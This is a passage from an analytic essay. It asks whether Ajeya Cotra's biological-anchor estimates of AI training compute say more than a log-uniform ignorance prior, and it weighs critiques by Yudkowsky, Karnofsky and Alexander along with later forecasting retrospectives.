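# Do biological anchors for AI training compute say more than an ignorance prior?

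## The anchors, their range and the prior they are compared with

Biological anchors are quantities from biology that forecasters use to estimate how much computation training a very capable AI system would take. One example is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra tried to estimate when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

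Cotra counted computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication performed by a computer chip. Her lowest anchor is about 10^24 FLOP and her highest about 10^41, a gap of seventeen orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Critics reply that a range so wide fits almost any arrival date, and that she might as well have spread her probability evenly across it. Whether they are right depends on where the anchors come from, how much probability she placed on each, and what an even spread would look like.

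### How the report arrives at a date

Cotra's central quantity is the compute requirement, the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020 if researchers had perhaps two to five years to design the training run. She estimates this for a single model, many copies of which would do the transformative work. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the report on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that Cotra thinks many interacting systems may be a more likely route, but keeps the single run as a useful reference case.

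Nobody knows the compute requirement, so the model represents it as a probability distribution. The requirement falls over time as algorithms improve. Hernandez and Brown found that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a doubling of efficiency about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed a slower doubling, every two to three years, because image recognition is simple and well understood compared with human-level AI. Meanwhile, the largest affordable training run grows as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Cotra started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and had the price of computation halve every 2.5 years. She put the most expensive run at $1 billion in 2025 and had that sum double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of GDP.

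If the requirement was 10^33 FLOP in 2020, it would fall to 10^31 by 2040, because efficiency that doubles every two to three years improves roughly tenfold in a decade. The biggest run in 2040 would cost about $180 billion, and a dollar would buy about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. That gives nearly 5 × 10^30 FLOP, about half the requirement. On these inputs, the requirement becomes affordable a year later, in 2041. The full model repeats this calculation for every value in the distribution, and the probability for any year is the total probability of all the requirements that have become affordable by then.

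Forecasters often combine the two kinds of progress into one number, effective compute, which is the FLOP of a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, here 2020. A run of 10^30 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10^31 effective FLOP.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and a nearly 80% chance by the end of the century. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Strictly, these are dates by which the training run would be affordable. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, quotes Cotra's report as saying that the model estimates when enough computation "would be attainable for some AI project", on business-as-usual trends. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the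 very short term, since data, testing or regulation could delay it, and to understate the chance late in the century, when somebody would probably have found another path to it. She settled on reading the output as a rough central estimate.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced the report, Cotra wrote that the numbers were "very much in flux" because most of her attention had gone to the structure of the framework. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox compared her growth rates in 2025 with real data from 2020 to 2025 and found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. That is an error in the trends, and it doesn't settle whether the anchors themselves were any good.

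### Where each anchor comes from

All but one of the anchors start from the computing speed of the human brain. Joe Carlsmith, another analyst at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and Cotra took 10^15 as her central value. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, so assuming that each fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to about one FLOP gives roughly that value.

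**Lifetime.** Cotra allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for a person to go from infancy to peak productivity. Multiplying 10^15 FLOP per second by 10^9 seconds gives 10^24 FLOP. People usually quote that figure, but Cotra did not think it was the likeliest requirement even if the lifetime comparison was the right one. Machines learn from far more data than people do: GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, on ten thousand lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. A comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts also suggested that manufacturing the human version costs three to five orders of magnitude more. She moved the median up by three orders of magnitude,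 "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, to 10^27 FLOP.

Cotra made a second adjustment on economic rather than biological grounds. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation, or a few orders of magnitude more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have spent the money already. So Cotra set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27, by less at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon network distribution, and hardly changed the others. It also raised the lifetime median again, to about 10^28 FLOP.

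**Neural networks with three horizons.** Here Cotra asked what it would cost to train a network about as powerful as a brain using the methods of 2020. She allowed such a network 10^16 FLOP for every second of human-speed work, ten times the brain's figure, on the ground that engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. The training cost is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and K and α are constants fitted to existing systems. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of training examples. Larger networks need more of them, and with α at about 0.8 the number grows a little more slowly than the network does.

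Cotra illustrates the formula with a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, which has 3 × 10^9 parameters and runs at 10^11 FLOP per second. It must learn to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. A person takes some hours to learn a game, so she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had spent that much on training a model to do this, so she was not surprised that nobody had succeeded.

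She needed a parameter count for the brain-sized network. Existing networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a network working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, a little below the number of synapses in the brain.

The remaining variable is the horizon length, which is how long a task the model must work through in training before it gets useful feedback. Predicting the next word of a text gives feedback almost at once, while founding a company might give it only after ten years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. One of her arguments for long horizons is that a model that could transform the economy would have to learn new skills about as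 efficiently as a person does. Ordinary training methods are nowhere near that, and in animals the ability came from natural selection, with feedback roughly once a generation. Her case for short horizons is that people can rate a model's intermediate steps, that long chains of reasoning break down into short ones, and that skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones.

She split the possibilities into three bands, each covering three orders of magnitude with equal weight on each order: one second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about a week and a half, and a week and a half to about 32 years. The medians are 10^31 FLOP for the short horizon, 3 × 10^34 for the medium and 10^38 for the long. Alexander's review rounds these to 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, and many later discussions use the rounded set, which is one order of magnitude too low for the short horizon and two orders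 too low for the long.

**Genome.** The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information. Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains directly, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Cotra therefore kept the 10^16 FLOP per second, replaced the parameter count with the number of bytes in the genome, and set the horizon at one to 32 years. The median is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, usually rounded to 10^33. She had doubts about this anchor because mice have genomes of nearly the same size as ours. By the same logic, a mouse-like learner of new games should have cost only a couple of million dollars to train in 2020, but none existed.

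The **evolution anchor**, the highest, is all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed since neurons appeared about 600 million years (10^16 seconds) ago. Cotra estimated that tiny creatures account for most of it, and took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, running at 10^4 FLOP per second, with about 10^21 alive at any moment. That makes 10^25 FLOP per second, and 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. She said she had spent less time on this figure than on any other. Ahuja and Schmidt later re-examined it in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, but the forecast used 10^41.

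### The weights

| Anchor | Figure usually quoted (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 10^27, then 10^28 after the market adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10% |
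| More than any anchor | none | none | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the true requirement is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts. The forecast is the weighted sum of the six distributions. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI does not arrive this century, so the model's probability of it arriving by 2100 could not exceed 90%, whatever the price of chips.

Cotra set these weights by judgment, not by formula, working down from the top. She thought it about 90% likely that the computation of all evolution, or less, would be enough, partly because natural selection was so wasteful. Ecology set the size of animal populations, and many of those animals added nothing to the search for intelligence. She put about 80% on the long-horizon network, or something needing less computation, being enough, and called that anchor her "naive default view". The three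 lowest anchors got 35% between them. The medium-horizon network got the most weight because she thought several tricks for shortening the horizon would probably work in part. On Cotra's numbers, 10^41 is a soft upper bound, meaning that the true value will probably, though not certainly, fall below it.

Cotra thought a reasonable person might put the chance that the evolution figure falls short at 25% instead of 10%, and could see how someone might give the long-horizon network or anything needing less compute only a one-in-three chance. She said that how to divide the remaining probability depended on intuitions that vary between people. The forecast therefore involves judgment at two stages. Cotra positions each distribution using arithmetic on biological quantities, with some hand adjustment, and then weights it by her opinion of the argument behind it.

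### Seventeen orders or twenty

People describe the range sometimes as seventeen orders of magnitude and sometimes as twenty. Both figures have a basis, but they measure different things.

The raw lifetime figure, 10^24, and the evolution figure, 10^41, are seventeen orders of magnitude apart. The medians Cotra used are thirteen or fourteen orders apart, because she raised the lifetime anchor to 10^27 and then to 10^28. She gave both anchors a standard deviation of about five orders, with the lifetime anchor's long tail toward higher values and the evolution anchor's toward lower. Counting the tails, the combined distribution spans "over 20 orders of magnitude", according to *Direct Approach* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Cotra's own phrase "almost twenty orders" refers to how far the evolution figure lies above any run that a developer could reasonably afford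 in 2020.

The underlying brain estimate is also open to challenge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the human brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least a hundred thousand times Cotra's central figure. At that rate, a human lifetime alone would take about 10^29 FLOP. Cotra's range is wide, but someone else starting from biology could still arrive at a different one.

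For the comparison with a state of ignorance, the plainest choice is the span from 10^24 to 10^41.

### A forecast that knows only the range

An ignorance prior is a probability distribution meant to express no knowledge of a quantity beyond its possible range. For a quantity that might be a thousand times larger or smaller, the usual choice is the log-uniform prior, which gives the same probability to every order of magnitude between two endpoints. There are seventeen orders of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^41, so each gets 1/17, or about 6%. The median is about 10^32.5, and the chance of a requirement below 10^30 is 6/17, or about 35%.

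The prior is uniform over the logarithm of FLOP, so each factor of ten within its range gets the same probability. Cotra treated horizon lengths the same way within each of her three bands. A prior uniform over FLOP itself would be a very confident forecast of an enormous requirement, with 90% of its probability between 10^40 and 10^41, because nine-tenths of the numbers below 10^41 lie in that range.

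The question can now take a precise form. The anchors add information to the extent that Cotra's distribution departs from the log-uniform one, and the standard measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called information gain. Divide the range into orders of magnitude, write p for the probability that the forecast gives to an order and q for the probability that the prior gives to it, and then

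information gain = Σ p × log2(p / q)

with the sum running over all the orders. The unit is the bit. A forecast identical to the prior scores zero. If a forecaster could rule out nine of the seventeen orders and knew nothing about the remaining eight, the gain would be log2(17/8), about 1.1 bits. Certainty about a single order would be worth log2(17), about 4.1 bits, and a forecast in whole orders cannot do better than that.

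This measure counts how far a forecast moves from the prior, not whether it moves in the right direction, so a forecaster who ruled out the wrong nine orders of magnitude would also have gained 1.1 bits. The score depends on the starting range too. The endpoints 10^24 and 10^41 are biological anchors, so a prior spread between them already uses two of the six. The gain therefore measures only what the remaining anchors, the weights and the market adjustment contribute within those limits. Someone who knew only that the answer lay between 1 and 10^100 FLOP would gain about 2.6 bits just from learning that it lies between 10^24 and 10^41.

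## The case that the range is too wide to be informative

In his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described two ways to read Cotra's list of anchors. A pessimist would point out that the highest is a hundred quadrillion times the lowest, and that a gap like that "barely constrains our expectations at all". An optimist might be glad that none of them came out at 5 FLOP or 10^9999 FLOP.

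Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to start the field of AI safety, had already gone further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a series of imaginary conversations. In one, a character called Humbali proposes that human-level AI is unlikely while the best supercomputers perform only 10^7 operations per second, and hard to avoid once they reach 10^19. Yudkowsky answers that with a range so wide, a forecaster is more likely to hit the truth by coincidence. He invented that range himself; it isn't Cotra's. But he makes nearly the same remark to a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy. "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you," he says, though if you spread your bets widely enough, one of them may be right by luck.

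Critics tend to conflate three complaints. The first is that the range is wide. The second is that the brain's use of computation has no bearing on how much an AI will need, so no range based on it could help. The third is a suspicion that a model with many adjustable inputs will produce whatever date its author already expected. Each complaint calls for different evidence, and Cotra's forecast does better against some than others.

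### Six estimates with one error in common

Averaging several estimates helps when their errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. If every estimate shares a mistake, the average has it too. This makes Yudkowsky's remark about doing a wrong thing in several ways a reasonable objection to Cotra's anchors. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about the speed of the brain, for example, every anchor except evolution moves up by at least five orders of magnitude.

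Cotra reserved a 10% probability for a compute requirement above every anchor. This makes some allowance for an error shared by all the anchors, but only one that makes them too low.

Yudkowsky thought the extra calculations did harm. He argued that the many methods and caveats would make readers trust the report more, when an estimate that uncertain should have been thrown out and started again.

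All of this would also apply to a narrow range. Six anchors that agreed to within a factor of ten could share an error just as easily, and their agreement would make the error harder to notice.

### The twenty-watt comparison

Yudkowsky argues that if comparing AI's resource use with the brain's were a sound way to forecast AI, it should work for energy as well as for computation. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People reject the energy comparison because they know how neurons pump ions and how transistors switch, and can see how little the two have in common. He says they accept the computation comparison only because they don't know how brains use computation or how the first human-level AI will. If they learned the details of either, that comparison would look just as futile.

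Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled designer could build a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations than the brain uses. His reasoning was that a typical neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second at most, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate many slow parallel steps by doing them one after another, but slow parallel hardware can't in general imitate a long sequence of fast steps. This argument puts the true requirement below the biological figure, which is in tension with the claim that the biological figure is irrelevant.

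In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky described the conditions under which he would take an anchor based on power consumption seriously. Researchers could measure the power that goes into useful computation, excluding waste, and AI systems would get reliably better as that power rose. Systems running on an insect's power would have roughly an insect's abilities, and machines would be starting to succeed at things like vision and speech just as their useful power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also be no better measure available. Karnofsky thought computation came close to meeting these conditions, unlike power.

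Much of what has happened since supports him on the link between computation and ability. In a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that improvement in AI since 2020 has come from building giant data centres, and that researchers have been able to express better algorithms as a multiple of computation. The same is not true of watts, except insofar as they power computation.

But this shows only that computation matters for AI. The anchors also need the brain's particular amount to mark a threshold, and the evidence for that is thinner. Cotra compared the StarCraft program AlphaStar with a honeybee, which has about the same computing power, and judged them about equally impressive. Alexander asked what they were supposed to be impressive at: "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" He put more weight on a table by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher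 who advised Cotra, that compared natural and human designs. The natural designs were usually better by a few orders of magnitude, though the estimates spanned five. If that pattern extends to minds, the brain's figure is much better than no estimate, but it has a large error.

### Why a good hardware forecast didn't give a date

AI researchers were already arguing in the 1970s about whether hardware or knowledge was holding the field back. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who was trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions, concluded that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theory on the scale of "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

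In Yudkowsky's account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at any given level of knowledge. Available computing power is rising on a trend that is easy to extrapolate. Knowledge is rising too, but nobody has a good unit for it. Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about how much computing power each level of knowledge would require. He is confident that supply will eventually meet the requirement, because supply keeps rising and the requirement falls as knowledge grows, but predicting when would require knowing how both change over time.

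He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the cleverest person alive has an IQ of 190. If destroying the world now takes an IQ of 200, it becomes possible in fifteen years. If it takes 250, it becomes possible in ninety years, and if it takes 185, it became possible seven and a half years ago. Even an exact trend gives no date unless today's threshold is known, and five different guesses at that threshold wouldn't help if all of them were groundless.

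Yudkowsky's real example is Moravec's forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled up from the retina, the best-understood part of the visual system, to an estimate of 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010, and they reached it in 2008. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec therefore expected human-level AI around 2010, and was wrong because he had little to go on besides the hardware trend.

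Commenters on the essay, including Christiano, disputed that reading. The book predicts that a humanlike computer will cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and Christiano took the forecast to be roughly 2010 to 2030, with wide error bars. Another commenter found a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. If they are right, the forecast of AI itself hasn't clearly failed yet.

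Moravec did change his mind, though. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, on computers running 10^14 instructions per second. His estimate of the brain's computing power was now ten times higher, and his date was at least twenty years later. At the growth rate Yudkowsky has him use in the dialogue, computing power increases tenfold in only three or four years, so most of the delay must have come from something other than the higher estimate.

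The largest omission from Moravec's 1988 estimate was training. At the time, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, and neural networks of more than a few layers didn't work. A machine running at Moravec's 10^13 operations per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10^20 operations. Cotra's median for the medium-horizon network is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, fourteen orders of magnitude more. Moravec thought his estimate could be off by one order of magnitude, or at worst three, and no sensible error bar on the speed of the brain would have covered that gap. Yudkowsky worries that Cotra corrected this mistake but remained exposed to the next one of its kind. He points out that an earlier forecaster, who added up the computation in all of evolution, also thought he was correcting Moravec.

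Karnofsky defends the old forecast on different grounds. His own median for transformative AI was around 2060. If that is about right, the 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020, made when nobody had a plan for building the technology, looks much better than the common opinion that it was too remote to think about. This is a fair point, but it depends on an arrival date that nobody knows yet, and a single forecast can land fairly near the truth by luck.

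Ignorance of one factor need not ruin the whole calculation. Cotra's model has a term for each of Yudkowsky's factors, and because hardware grows exponentially, an error in the compute requirement becomes a delay of definite length. The Moravec character in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that even an error of three orders of magnitude delays his forecast by only ten years. The uncertainty in the date is therefore proportional to the uncertainty in the requirement, measured in orders of magnitude, and the dispute is over how large that uncertainty is.

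The forecast first went wrong on the growth of knowledge about algorithms. According to Alexander's retrospective, Cotra came close on spending and chip prices but assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the measured rate was closer to 200%. That error was enough to put the forecast off by decades. Yudkowsky had said that knowledge was hard to graph, and here he was right. He had also expected new methods to make the graph invalid, as deep learning had done to earlier ones, but Alexander thinks this has not happened as of 2026.

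Christiano's 2021 comments on computer chess show that an estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the level of performance at which it is measured. A modern program could have won the 1995 world championship with about a fiftieth of the computation that the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. At the 2015 standard of play, however, software looked far more important than it did at the 1995 standard, because nobody could scale the old programs up to that level. Cotra took her estimate mainly from image recognition.

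### Thirty years away, whenever you ask

Alexander also wrote a parody of the method, in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, he uses its diameter as his anchor. The largest ship of 1858 is 200 metres long, and the parody puts the moon's diameter at 350,000 metres, about a tenth of the true figure, so the gap is 10.8 doublings. Ships have been doubling in length about every fifteen years, but he rounds this up to eighteen as a precaution and arrives at 2052, Cotra's median. With fifteen he would have got 2020. The parody also illustrates the point about irrelevance, since ship size has nothing to do with rockets, but the scientist gets the date he wants by rounding.

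Yudkowsky half-jokingly accuses Cotra of tuning her model to give a thirty-year forecast. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that any forecast of human-level AI will put it thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report gave a median that she rounded to 2050. When the Open Philanthropy character in his dialogue mentions the model's rate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" got it to thirty years so exactly.

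Platt's law, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, holds only loosely. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec forecast 22 years ahead, and so did Ray Kurzweil, who said in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023. Yudkowsky himself, as a teenager in 1999, predicted 2020. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did say thirty years in 1993, but he cited Platt in the same speech, and Yudkowsky suspects that Vinge chose the number as a joke at his own expense.

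Matthew Barnett, commenting under the essay, took a collection of past forecasts assembled by the research group AI Impacts, added a line marking thirty years ahead, and thought Platt's law held up well for something half in jest. Karnofsky looked at the same chart and doubted that a proper trend line would fall near Barnett's. Barnett then fitted a trend by ordinary least squares, which finds the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. The result supported Karnofsky, since the trend put forecasts made in 2020 more than thirty years ahead. Because squaring the distances gives a few extreme forecasts a lot of influence, Barnett dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary. The remaining forecasts followed Platt's law fairly well, with a median 25 years ahead.

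It isn't obvious what a good fit would prove. As Alexander noted, forecasts have to be some number of years ahead on average, and 25 or 30 is no more damning than another number. A forecast date that recedes by a year every year would matter, because it carries no information about the world. Alexander thought forecasts had roughly followed this pattern if one compares 1960 with the present, but not clearly since 1980.

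Since 2020, forecasts from this framework have not followed Platt's law, the observation that forecasters tend to put advanced AI about thirty years away. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, eighteen years ahead. Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023 to let AI speed up its own development, and got 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Under Platt's law, the three forecasts would have been 2052, 2053 and 2055.

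Those changes do show how far the date depends on the inputs. In 2022, Alexander gave the lifetime anchor more weight, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's, and assumed that chip prices would fall more slowly and algorithms would improve faster. Some of these changes offset others, so his median shifted by only thirteen years, to about 2065. Karnofsky writes that his own median was forty years away, while people he knew had read the same analysis and settled on fifteen or fewer. He offered this as evidence that the report doesn't push its readers toward thirty years, but Alexander's pessimist could use it to argue that the report hardly constrains them.

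The suspicion of tuning is weaker for spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, because anyone can measure their past trends and replace Cotra's guesses with the measured rates, as Crox did. Nobody can measure the compute requirement until transformative AI exists. The weights on the anchors are still matters of opinion, so that part of the objection stands.

### What the width does and doesn't cost

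Cotra puts only 15% of the weight on the two anchors at the ends of the range, lifetime and evolution, combined, so the pessimist is wrong to treat every part of the range as equally likely. A forecast can cover seventeen orders of magnitude and still strongly favour some of them. If a forecaster spread 80% of the probability evenly over five of the seventeen and the rest evenly over the other twelve, the gain over the log-uniform prior would be about 0.8 bits. This modest gain is about the same as the gain from ruling out seven of the seventeen orders and treating the other ten as equally likely.

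How much a reader learns from a wide forecast also depends on what they believed before. Karnofsky had in mind people whose instinct is that transformative AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. They learn a lot from a calculation that gives it a 50% chance of arriving by mid-century, even if the range is wide. If someone already expects transformative AI soon for unrelated reasons, Karnofsky says the report gives them no argument for changing their mind.

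If the brain's use of computation is irrelevant to AI, a narrow range would be no better than a wide one. Yudkowsky dismissed Moravec's estimate, which was supposed to be accurate to within about an order of magnitude, on the same grounds as Cotra's. He would presumably have objected even more to a single anchor at 10^33 FLOP than to six. Anyone who thinks the anchors are irrelevant should consider their spread their least important fault, though people who think they are relevant may accept it as an accurate reflection of how much uncertainty the anchors leave.

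The forecast favoured some dates over others. It gave transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, so if Crox's 2030 turns out to be right, Cotra will have put most of her probability on the wrong dates. A forecast that fitted any date could not be wrong in this way. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, made the opposite criticism to the pessimist's. He thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had let the compute requirement vary over many orders of magnitude but had entered chip prices and algorithmic progress as fixed rates. On the record so far, he was right, and the range of dates should have been wider.

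## The case that the anchors set bounds

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky explains that he relies on Cotra's forecast because he thinks it can show which arrival dates for transformative AI would be surprising. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of it. He thinks it unlikely that anybody will build transformative AI the way her model describes, by training one enormous network through trial and error on very long tasks. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and bring in money and data, and later systems to grow broader until some combination of them can automate much of scientific research. Climate scientists arrive at a particular figure by combining a best guess about each major influence on temperature, but Karnofsky doesn't think Cotra's model can pinpoint a date this way, because it leaves out factors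 that will almost certainly matter.

### An expensive method as a ceiling

Cotra described a method called the "big model path", which is to train a network somewhat larger than a brain on the hardest tasks people do. Suppose this would work and would take 10^34 FLOP. Then transformative AI can't require more than 10^34 FLOP, because developers could always use that method, though they may well find a cheaper one. Cotra wrote of transformative AI that by the time developers can afford the big model path, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". The cheaper route might be a kind of AI unrelated to today's machine learning, or a collection of separate technologies that together transform the economy. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* similarly argues that because the big model path relies so heavily on brute force, the date when it becomes affordable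 is a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI.

That alone would make Cotra's probabilities too low for every year, as she said. But she had also left out delays, which push the other way, and she had already counted some of the alternative routes. The weight she gave an anchor covered any method that might work with about that much compute, including methods nobody had thought of, and not only the training method she described for it. The described method often needed several things to go right. According to the passages Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, some of her technical advisers still considered the probabilities too low. Cotra thought it was unclear whether her probabilities were too high or too low overall, so she kept to a central estimate, though she admitted that she was weighing many different considerations in her head.

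In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she said the error from everything outside the model was considerable, but smaller than the model's uncertainty about the compute requirement.

### What Karnofsky infers from the ceiling

Karnofsky used the argument to give a probability for each of three years. The third column of the table shows how far another person's estimate could differ from his before he would struggle to understand it.

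| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | What developers could afford by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough in some of Cotra's scenarios, but hardly enough if training needs long-horizon tasks |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Huge training runs for models ten times the size of a brain |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% | As much computation as all animals in history have performed |

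These probabilities don't follow from computation alone. When Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if something didn't happen, he usually gives it a 60% to 65% chance. For 2060 he lowered this to 50%, because he thinks people who forecast something so dramatic carry a burden of proof. He also considered that researchers could spend those forty years working on everything other than computation.

The anchors' contribution is clearest for 2036. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* reports that Cotra's conservative assumptions give a 2% chance by 2036 and her aggressive ones give 45%. The conservative figure is well below 10%, the lowest probability Karnofsky could sympathise with, so his lower limit must come partly from something other than the anchors. He names one other source, which is that the boom in AI investment might reinforce itself in ways the model leaves out.

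Still, rough limits were enough for Open Philanthropy's decision. Cotra told Filan that the foundation mainly needed to know whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within ten to twenty years. If it did, the foundation could fund work aimed at existing AI companies and methods. If it was at least thirty years off, projects that take a generation to produce results, such as work with high school students, would become more attractive.

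### Would the brute-force method work?

The upper bound holds only if the method behind it would work, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. In 2021 he suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with existing techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In that case, Cotra's estimate of the compute this method needs puts no limit on what a working method would need. He added that the first successful design might not have the properties she was estimating, since a large part of it might not be a neural network. This second point does little to weaken the bound, because the argument allows for a different design to succeed first as long as it needs less compute.

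Karnofsky didn't defend the exact GPT design either, but he thought something not far from it was a strong contender, especially given decades to invent improvements and build training environments. He called this modified version of the assumption tentative but probably true, whereas Yudkowsky had called the original "tentative" and "probably false".

The next few years fit Karnofsky's view better. In the 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the regular relationship between computation and performance had mostly held. He found one notable break, around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation while answering a question, and he didn't consider it a new paradigm. This is good evidence against a ceiling just above GPT-3 for neural networks in general, but weaker evidence about the exact design Yudkowsky described, because developers kept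 improving their algorithms as they scaled up. It also doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue as far as transformative AI.

Few people dispute that researchers would look for cheaper methods, and Yudkowsky insists on it. He compares researchers to shoppers, who go where goods are "cheapest and delivered earliest". His example is mixture-of-experts, a way of training a large network in separate pieces, although he didn't expect that technique to be the answer. As Alexander sums up Yudkowsky's case for early dates, either deep learning succeeds quickly, or it is slow enough that somebody invents a better method first. Cotra's bounding argument has nearly the same structure, though she and Yudkowsky drew very different dates from it.

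The objection that training data may be scarce is harder to dismiss. One commenter under Karnofsky's reply pointed out that GPT-3's developers were lucky, because anyone who trains a system to predict the next word can use almost everything people have ever written. There may be no comparable supply for the skills that would transform an economy. Another replied that a company spending $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend a tenth as much on data, enough to employ 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year. The first commenter thought this seemed plausible only because the familiar examples are tasks for which data was easy to make.

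Karnofsky accepts that data might be a severe obstacle. A shortage would push the date back without changing the compute requirement, because a company could afford the training run but have nothing suitable to train on. The objection is therefore much stronger against his figure for 2036 than against his figure for 2100, since people would have had eighty years to solve the problem by then.

### A useless bound or a predictable overestimate

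Yudkowsky says biological figures provide almost no information about the compute requirement, but also that Cotra's dates are predictably too late. These complaints are hard to combine, and in his dialogue the Open Philanthropy character asks him to choose. If the big-model method would work with roughly the compute Cotra estimated, later discoveries will probably lower the requirement, so her dates are too late but are still a soft upper bound. If we know so little that AI could need far more compute than she estimated, her dates are not an upper bound, but nobody can call them predictably late.

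Yudkowsky's character replies that "there's some justice to that." He now says that the estimate, taken on its own terms, provides very little information about when AI will arrive. Separately, his own model of AI progress suggests that Cotra's dates are too late.

This revised position is consistent, because someone who knows roughly what the answer is can tell that an arbitrary number is too high. But it means he can no longer rely on an argument he makes earlier in the dialogue, that the most efficient known way to build a mind needs less compute as knowledge grows. That would make Cotra's figure an overestimate only if it were the compute needed by a method that works, and he doubts that it is. His claim that her dates are too late therefore has to rest on his own views about AI, and a reader who doesn't share them has no reason to accept it.

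### Evolution as the upper end

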